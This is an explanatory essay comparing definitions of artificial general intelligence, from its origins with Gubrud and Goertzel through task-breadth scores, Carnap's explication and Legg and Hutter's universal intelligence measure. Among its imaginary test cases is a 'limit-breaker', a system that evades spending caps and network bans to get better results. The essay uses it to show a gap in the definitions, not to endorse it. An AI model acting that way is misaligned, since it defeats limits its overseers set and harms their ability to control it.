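# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: breadth, learning, autonomy and preserved constraints

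## What a definition of artificial general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with general ability, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does only one job. Researchers, companies and governments define it differently. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and gives little credit for skills it already has. A few recent proposals also require the system to keep certain limits intact while it optimises and changes itself.

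So one system can be AGI by OpenAI's definition and not by Chollet's, and neither side need have any fact about the system wrong.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about arms races. He worried about a war machine that could run without people. He defined the phrase as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He did not require consciousness, or any competence irrelevant to the job. His definition already combines a hardware comparison, an ability to learn and a test of whether the machine can replace a worker. Gubrud did not need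 to separate these, because his argument about war depended on machines replacing people.

Ben Goertzel did not know of that paper when he was looking for a book title in about 2002. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said he thought this title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2007, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, though Goertzel remembers 2005.

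The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the term "strong AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", is needlessly insulting to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. Philosophers had also already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He liked that "AGI" echoes the "g factor", the common ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. He was less happy with the word "general". He conceded that no real system is equally good at everything, so generality has to be a matter of degree, and he distinguished how general a system is from how intelligent it is.

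A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, led to an annual AGI conference, which began in Memphis in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. By then the term referred to a group of researchers as well as a goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* as an attempt to return to the field's original aim after years of work on single tasks. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI at the time, heard the term as pejorative, implying that those who pursued AGI were doing the real work and everyone else was wasting time. She points out that some of the "narrow" projects, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field.

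### Definition, measure and threshold

Fever is a state in which the body holds its temperature above the usual level. A thermometer measures that temperature, and a school sends a child home at 38 degrees. The school's rule doesn't define fever, and the school would still have to choose a cutoff if it had a better thermometer.

People often confuse the definition of AGI with a measure of it or a threshold for it. A definition states what AGI is. A measure gives how much of it a system has, usually as a test score. A threshold is the amount at which somebody agrees to call the system AGI.

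In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety defined AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. The team measures this with a score over ten cognitive domains, taken from a well-tested psychological model of human abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. The score doesn't settle whether 90% would be enough, or whether a brilliant result in one domain can make up for near-failure in another. The second question already matters for GPT-5's generation of models. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the team found a jagged profile, strong in knowledge-dense areas and critically weak in long-term memory storage.

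A threshold can also exist with hardly any definition behind it. Fletcher and Vu Khan discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. They note that it is unclear what it would mean for an AGI to "generate" that profit. A company might reach the figure with a mediocre product and a very good sales force. The Levels of AGI paper by Google DeepMind researchers has the opposite problem. It names ordered levels but, as Scientific American points out, doesn't list the tasks on which to grade a system.

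The "human" in a threshold such as "human level" could be the best performer at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. Aguilera Briones adds that the comparison also depends on which tasks are chosen, what access to tools and information is allowed, and how much effort is made. Two people can agree on a definition and on every test result and still disagree about whether a system has reached human level, because one is comparing it with a surgeon and the other with a passer-by.

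Some people would rather not set a threshold for AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2024 that he had stopped thinking of AGI as a moment in time. This position is coherent because "more general than" can have a clear meaning even when nobody agrees on a cut-off for "general". But it is of little use to someone drafting a contract or statute, who needs a way to decide whether a system counts as AGI.

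### Replacing a vague term with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for turning a loose concept into a precise one, and set out the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The loose concept is the explicandum and its replacement is the explicatum. Carnap required clarifying the explicandum with examples and informal explanations before replacing it (quoted in De Benedetto, 2023). This step settles which use of the word is meant. For example, someone who wants an exact concept of a true sentence can set aside the use of "true" in "true friend".

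Carnap then had four standards for judging the replacement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* lists in its supplement on him:

- exactness: the new concept belongs to a clear framework, with rules for its use;
- similarity: it preserves the intended uses of the old one, though not every application;
- fruitfulness: it helps people state laws or connect with theories that already work;
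- simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on everything else, the simplest wins.

All four come in degrees, and they can conflict. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, against ordinary usage, because the revised category was more useful for research. A definition of AGI may likewise surprise people if that makes it more useful. But Fletcher and Vu Khan remark that Google's search engine has been better than any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody has ever called it AGI. A definition that included it would have to be extraordinarily fruitful to be worth having.

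Similarity is harder to apply to "AGI" than to "fish", because the use of "AGI" has changed, and a definition's similarity to earlier use depends on which year's use it is compared with. The machines Gubrud described could run a mine and pilot an aeroplane. Mitchell recounts that when robots kept failing at simple object handling, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world and came to require only mastery of what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

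A definition based on a test score most easily fails the standard of fruitfulness. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which applies Carnap's standards to definitions of intelligence, cites his warning from psychology. Researchers had defined certain quantities by exact descriptions of tests, expecting to find laws that connected the scores with other things. They found no such laws and eventually dropped the quantities. Defining AGI as "a score of 85 on test X" would be exact but could prove just as unfruitful, particularly if developers trained their systems on test X.

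Carnap's own work on confirmation shows how explication can separate two ideas that share one word. When scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now likely, which Carnap wrote as P(H | E) > t: the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed value t. Or they may mean that H is more probable with the evidence than without it, P(H | E) > P(H). If t is 50% and a result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 5% to 30%, the result confirms the hypothesis only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that this absurd result came from mixing the two senses, since some of the assumptions concerned likelihood and others concerned support.

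Many arguments about AGI follow the same pattern. One person points to the range of a system's abilities, another points to how poorly it learns, and each thinks the other is denying something obvious. In Aguilera Briones's view, the leading proposals describe different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one.

Carnap's method does not identify a correct definition either. On his approach, an explicatum can only suit a purpose better or worse, and people have to argue about that on grounds independent of the competing definitions. An economist forecasting wages and an engineer designing a learning algorithm may each do well with a definition that would be useless to the other.

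Peter Strawson objected that this procedure changes the subject, because whoever asked the original question gets an answer to a new one. Carnap replied that the problem usually lay in the original question, which was difficult because ordinary language is imprecise. His reply seems good enough for a research programme. It is weaker where the old word is already used in law or commerce, because a party who signed a contract about "AGI" wants to know what the term means in that contract, and an improved concept may not help.

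In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) uses nearly the same four standards to define "artificial intelligence": similarity to common usage, a sharp boundary, fruitful research and simplicity. His "sharp boundary" is closer to a yes-or-no concept than Carnap's exactness is, since an exact concept can be a matter of degree, as temperature is. Applying these standards, Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Many researchers who accept the standards would not arrive at this definition, which is some evidence that the standards narrow the options but are not enough to select one.

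### The families of definition

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, sorts definitions of AGI into four families and criticizes each.

Task-breadth definitions require a system to perform any intellectual task that a person can, about as well as a competent person. One can observe this in principle, but the list of tasks is endless, and Kriuk notes that a very large collection of narrow capabilities could nearly satisfy the definition while missing its point. Task-transfer definitions require that the system can learn any such task from a reasonable amount of experience. They have to settle whether learning means following examples in a prompt, adjusting the model's weights on new data, or retraining it from scratch. Capability-ensemble definitions list components such as reasoning, planning, memory and perception, but no list is ever complete. Unifying-mechanism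 definitions require a single underlying process that produces the abilities, such as universal inductive inference or a self-improving learner. Kriuk finds these attractive in theory but says the proposed mechanisms tend to be uncomputable, unverifiable or too abstract to refute.

Definitions based on breadth and definitions based on learning can overlap. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which sounds like breadth, while Chollet focuses on acquiring skill. Yet *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) finds that Chollet's formalism resembles theirs.

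Aguilera Briones sorts the field differently, by what each definition treats as the unit of achievement: task performance, economic substitution for workers, a place in a scheme of capabilities, a psychometric profile, or efficiency in acquiring skills. Proponents of a sixth position refuse to name a unit. He then tested one strong claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under the performance-based definitions. Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. He did the selection and scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so his results are of little use for judging the newest systems. They do show that the same claim can pass or fail depending on the family of definitions applied.

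For comparison, most of these definitions can be grouped into breadth definitions and learning definitions. Under breadth definitions, a system is AGI if it performs well enough across a wide enough range of tasks or domains. This group includes definitions based on task breadth, lists of capabilities, economic substitution and psychometric profiles. Learning definitions are based on how well the system acquires new skills, and include task transfer and skill-acquisition efficiency. Neither classification has a separate category for autonomy definitions, which require the system to act without human direction. Kriuk's omission is odd because his preface describes general systems as ones that form their own goals.

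Neither Kriuk's four families nor Aguilera Briones's scored definitions include a constraint definition, under which a system is AGI only if specified constraints still hold as it optimises, adapts or modifies itself. A constraint is a condition that a system's states, actions or updates must satisfy, rather than a quantity it tries to increase. If a trading program must earn as much as possible without ever borrowing more than a million dollars, the borrowing limit is a constraint and earnings are the quantity to increase. A system could meet any of Kriuk's four families of definitions and still discard every limit it started with. Aguilera Briones mentions corporate safety levels, but treats them as deployment rules and leaves them out of the scored definitions.

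### Five test cases

Carnap's clarification step requires examples. The five imaginary systems below are useful because each is strong in one respect and weak in another. A typical example, such as a pocket calculator, is not much help here because every definition excludes it.

- The fixed-weights agent does most desk work competently, from drafting contracts to debugging software. Its weights never change after training, so it can adapt to information given during use but keeps no lasting skill from it.
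- The router passes each incoming task to one of many thousands of narrow programs, every one of them excellent at its own job. No program shares anything it has learned with another.
- The quick learner starts out knowing almost nothing. Give it a few hours with an unfamiliar game or trade and it becomes competent.
- The limit-breaker is broadly capable, learns well and works unsupervised. When a spending cap or a ban on network access stands between it and a better result, it finds a way round.
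- The narrow controller keeps a chemical reactor within set bounds of temperature and pressure, and has never let it stray outside them under any disturbance. It can do nothing else.

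## Definitions by range of cognitive tasks

A breadth definition has to say how many kinds of task a system must handle and how well. Of the two most developed versions, one is a grid of levels that researchers at Google DeepMind drew up in 2023, leaving the choice of tasks for later. The other, by a team led by Dan Hendrycks, starts with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. The team published scores for two models in 2025.

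### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier accounts of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and proposes six principles for defining it. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. A system that could do the work should qualify even if nobody deploys it. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life. Finally, the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as AGI itself.

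The grid has six levels of performance, and at each level a system is either narrow or general. The example ratings below date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
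| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet |

A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but their mathematics and factual accuracy were only Emerging, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. The same models therefore appear in the grid twice, which has led to confusion in at least one later paper. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the "Competent" narrow rating and adds that the models had reached no level of AGI, although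 the grid puts them at the first level, Emerging. The confusion is partly due to the label "Emerging AGI", which sounds like AGI even though Morris and colleagues think their Competent level best fits what many earlier writers meant by the term.

The grid divides generality much more coarsely than performance, into only narrow and general. It has no column for a system that could do 40% of all office work, which is well past narrow and well short of general. Morris and colleagues also don't specify what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect a very high percentage but less than 100, since people's abilities are uneven too. Because nobody could list every task, they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. Showing that a system isn't general is easier, since a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

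### Ten components of human ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and how good it is at them. They base their score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities.

The map comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that rise and fall together. Psychologists give many tests to a large number of people. People who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at folding imaginary paper, so the theory groups both skills under one broader ability, visual processing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the resulting three layers, with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid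 reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and the g factor, which the name "AGI" echoes, at the top.

One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the bodily abilities and use ten components, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Component | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
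| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
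| Visual processing | count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each component has smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning is worth ten points, with two for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know), one for planning and one for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from simple feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

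A person grades the system against a description of each task, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions, and another grader may reach a different total. The team usually treats a good result on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, partly because companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the test.

In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, so GPT-5's 57% does not show what a 2026 model would score. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

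A test that is informative about people may also be uninformative about a machine. Repeating a string of digits is worth testing in people because those who do it well tend to do other things well, but a ten-line program can repeat a million digits and do nothing else. The correlations behind the theory come from human test-takers, and Morris and colleagues had already warned against using psychological tests on computers without first checking that they are suitable. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they test dozens of narrow abilities directly, so they have less need to infer one from another. The digit program would score close to zero on their test.

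### Combining uneven scores

Adding up ten equally weighted components gives the same result as taking their arithmetic mean. If a system scores 100% on nine components and 0% on the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. Its minimum score is also 0%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places these rules in one family, the generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p,

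M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores drag the result down more. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1 and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati describes p as setting how far a strength may compensate for a weakness. Here is the same system with nine perfect components and three different values for the tenth:

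| Rule | Tenth component 0% | Tenth component 1% | Tenth component 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 63 | 79 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 | 53 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The geometric mean rises from 0 to 63 when the weak component's score goes from 0 to 1, but gains only 16 more when that score goes from 1 to 10. If a grader is unsure whether to record "no ability" or "a trace of ability", that choice could determine most of the result.

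Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean is too generous and the harmonic mean too harsh, so he averages the power means for every exponent p from −1 (harmonic) to 1 (arithmetic). This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, though he starts from a GPT-5 total of 58%, and the current paper has 57%. The system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get about 36%. He replaces zeros with a tiny positive number because a single zero would otherwise make the geometric mean zero. This is how he gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 despite its zero for memory storage. With a replacement a thousand times smaller, it would have been 8%.

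As support, he observes that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and, with enough benchmarks to choose from, one could find a match for almost any number.

His appendix shows a bigger problem for strict rules. When he applies an unweighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 falls from 70% to about 5% because of its zero for adaptation, which is worth one point in a hundred overall. The result therefore depends on how finely the abilities are divided, and with fine enough divisions everyone has a zero somewhere.

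Whether the sum or the minimum better measures generality depends on how many of the ten abilities real tasks need. If every job needed only one, the system with a zero could do nine jobs in ten, and 90% would be a fair score. If every job needed all ten, it could do none, and the minimum would be the right measure. Most work falls between these extremes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits the minimum better than the sum they compute. They admit that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

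The difficulty does not affect their definition, because they place AGI at 100%, where all the rules give the same result. The choice of rule matters only for measuring how far a system is from AGI or for applying a lower threshold, such as 90%.

None of these rules distinguishes a zero on one component from a zero on another. A deaf historian loses the points for auditory processing, and a machine that retains nothing loses the points for memory storage. If both are perfect at everything else, they get the same score under every rule in the table, yet hardly anyone would think the two deficits equally relevant to general intelligence. To separate these cases, a definition has to specify which components are essential to general intelligence. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) offers a format for this, in which each family of tests has its own threshold and a system's worst result in every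 family must clear it. One could then set a low threshold for hearing and a high one for memory, but each would need its own justification.

### Which human is the standard

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March, lists ten "faculties" but does not combine them into a total score. Several of its authors also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Some faculties, such as memory and reasoning, resemble the components above, while others, such as attention, metacognition and social cognition, have no component of their own in the earlier list. Burnell and colleagues propose giving private tests to a system and to a large sample of people under the same conditions, then plotting the system's percentile for each faculty. So far they have drawn profiles only for three imaginary systems. Good tests of attention, metacognition, learning and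 social cognition are still scarce.

Their human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Morris and colleagues instead compare a system, task by task, with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Hendrycks and colleagues use a single well-educated adult as their reference, but they explain that a score of 100% describes someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on their list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. The list includes calculus, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

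One objection to all three definitions is that most people would not meet them. The clearest case is the Competent AGI standard of Morris and colleagues, which no person has ever met. The system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so its translations are compared with those of translators and its tax work with that of tax lawyers.

A bar set above the median on all ten faculties would exclude most of the sample used by Burnell and colleagues, although that sample looks more forgiving. They don't say that any particular profile amounts to AGI. Half the sample beats the median on any one faculty, so if the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat it on all of them (½ multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities are correlated, so the true figure would be higher. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation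 of 0.5, it would be one in eleven.

Whether a definition of AGI should set a standard that no individual meets depends on what the definition is for. Such a standard is reasonable for deciding whether a machine can replace workers, because an employer replacing a Finnish translator will compare the machine with a translator, not with the average person, who speaks no Finnish. It is a poor standard for deciding whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence that people have, since it would imply that people don't have it.

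A failing score also means different things for a person and a machine. A historian who can't do calculus could take a course, but a system that scores 0% for memory storage couldn't benefit from one.

### The argument that general intelligence is already here

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist used the point about ordinary people in a February 2026 commentary for *Nature*. The commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), concludes that it does.

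Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a common informal definition: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The authors it quotes start from this definition and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think people can still recognise clear cases, for example that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and the authors think machines should be judged the same way.

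*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), by Chen and colleagues, sets out three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarizes for the University of California. The first is roughly what a Turing test requires, basic literacy and adequate conversation. The paper gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which judges in March 2025 took for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers and that few people reach the third.

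Much of the argument is about what general intelligence does not require. A system need not form its own goals, because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it answered only when consulted. It need not have a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. It may state falsehoods confidently, as people do. It may also learn slowly, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one.

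The chess example covers slow learning, but GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it retained nothing appreciable at any speed. A chess master who forgets each new opening overnight would be a closer comparison. David Duffy, commenting under the Daily Nous post, accepts that kind of comparison and still sides with Chen and colleagues. He likens language models to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and thinks such a deficit doesn't stop someone from being generally intelligent.

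That seems right about people, and it counts against using the minimum as a rule for "general intelligence". But it doesn't help a system meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the full cognitive range of a well-educated adult. Aguilera Briones applied that definition to the claim that AGI has arrived, and the systems tested in 2025 failed it.

Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed an inconsistency. The authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric bias to count human tasks that need a body. They could easily fix this by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the authors switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same.

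Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. Earlier definitions only partly support this accusation. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, described AGI as having a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control", which Chen and colleagues do not require. But Shane Legg, who suggested the book's title, described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Chen and colleagues' definition is very close to his.

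Marcus also argues that impressive results on individual tasks don't establish general intelligence. In *agi versus broad shallow intelligence*, he calls language models "broad but shallow": they will attempt almost any problem in suitable language, but their answers can rarely be trusted. Morris and colleagues responded similarly in 2023 to an earlier claim that language models were already AGI, saying that range counts only when performance is adequate. The expert tier is meant to ensure that performance. Yet a gold medal shows how well a system does at its best, while Marcus's complaint is how often it fails at things that should be easy. Results from a wide range of tasks, including easy ones, would settle the matter better than more medals, though someone would have to collect them again for each generation of models.

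Chen and colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies this. She told Scientific American that abilities can work against each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but the same changing minds make them bad at long-term planning. Her objection doesn't rule out a breadth definition in which "general" means "able to do a great many things", because one can count the tasks a system does without assuming that a single intelligence lies behind them.

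### The router and the other test cases

Four of the five imaginary systems are fairly easy to classify. The fixed-weights agent does well on most desk work but would lose up to ten points for memory storage. The quick learner fails on its first day because it knows almost nothing. The narrow controller fails outright. The limit-breaker passes, since neither definition covers what a system refrains from doing. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies "propensities" and want separate tests for them.

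The router, which sends each task to one of thousands of excellent narrow programs, is harder to classify. Under Morris and colleagues' first principle, how it is built doesn't matter. Burnell and colleagues would also test a system as a whole, including its built-in modules. They point out that the brain has modules too, and that companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside. They admit the drawback that the same model then looks more intelligent with a better harness.

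Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such arrangements. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another, such as by feeding a model a very long prompt because it has no lasting memory. But they also say that anyone can grade a system on their tasks, and a grader who sees only the answers may not notice the contortion. A router with a program that saves every conversation and looks it up the next day would remember the address. With a good program for each narrow ability on the list, the router might score close to 100%.

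Some of their tests would be hard for the router. Following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory together, and programs that share nothing would do badly at it. The builder could add a film program, but can only do this for tasks they have thought of. The living benchmark guards against this better because testers keep adding tasks to it. Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, and the router lacks this ability when no program covers the skill. But the same paper leaves open whether a system must pass tests of this ability every time or whether they are a few tests among many. If they are a few among many, a large enough router could be a Competent AGI, or better.

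The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, uses an extreme case to argue that the right output doesn't guarantee intelligence. He imagines a look-up table big enough to handle any task that people can set through a keyboard. Its output would be faultless, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table might need to be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks this doesn't affect his argument.

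If he is right, a definition based purely on capabilities can't define intelligence. It could still be useful to an economist, because a table that translated perfectly would affect translators' wages as a mind would. The router is a weaker counterexample than the table because it has programs only for the tasks its builders foresaw, so a tester can expose it by choosing others. No one could object to the table without looking inside it, since it has an answer for everything.

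## Whether generality can be defined without choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks largely determines which systems look general. One way to avoid choosing is to count every task. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do this with a single equation in *Universal Intelligence*. Their informal definition refers to "a wide range of environments", which they took to mean every environment that a computer program can describe.

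### A score over every environment

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. An agent that keeps count may notice that the coins are biased and change its guess. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so it has to learn from its rewards, and any reward it misses while learning lowers its score.

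The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of play.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
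- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy π can expect in μ.
- K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, which favours simple environments. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and continues with 58. An intelligent agent should bet on the simple pattern even though it will sometimes lose. In another of their examples, a man offers a ten-dollar note in each round and hands it over if the player answers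 "Yes", but in the thirteenth round he shoots a player who answers "Yes". A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have survived that round by answering "No".

Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a very basic learner, which usually takes the action that has brought the most reward after a given observation and acts at random one time in ten. The basic learner scores higher because almost every environment has some regularity it can use, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Chess also has very little weight in the score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add 2^(−1000), which has about 300 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

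That seems right for Deep Blue, but law, medicine and most other things that people find difficult would also add little to the score, because nearly all of it comes from environments with very short programs. A system could overtake people in every profession and hardly change its score. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a person would do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

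Of the five test cases, this definition favors the quick learner most. The narrow controller scores almost zero, and so does the router, unless its builders included programs for the simplest environments. The fixed-weights agent is not penalized for having fixed weights, because a policy can use the whole history, but it loses reward if it forgets the early part. The limit-breaker is penalized only if the environment withholds reward when it breaks a limit. An enormous look-up table could also score well. Legg and Hutter accept this result for a similar table described by the philosopher Ned Block, because they define intelligence only by what an agent achieves.

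No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter don't think being impossible to compute exactly counts against a definition. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a random infinite sequence, although no set of checks can confirm that a given sequence meets it.

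### The choice of reference machine

The more serious difficulty is that K depends on the reference machine. Suppose one agent earns the full reward in a coin game and nothing in a maze, and another does the reverse. They do equally well in every other environment, so only the coin game and the maze affect the comparison. The programs here are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic simple.

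| Reference machine | K of coin game | K of maze | Coin player gains | Maze runner gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

On the first machine, the coin player gains eight times as much as the maze runner. The second machine is the same except that the two-bit program for the coin game now produces the maze, and the five-bit program for the maze now produces the coin game. If the coin game has no other program shorter than five bits, the ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed.

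Changing the reference machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Mathematicians usually disregard this difference, since three bits, for example, hardly matter to a string whose shortest program is a million bits long. But a three-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by eight, and environments with short programs dominate the score. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

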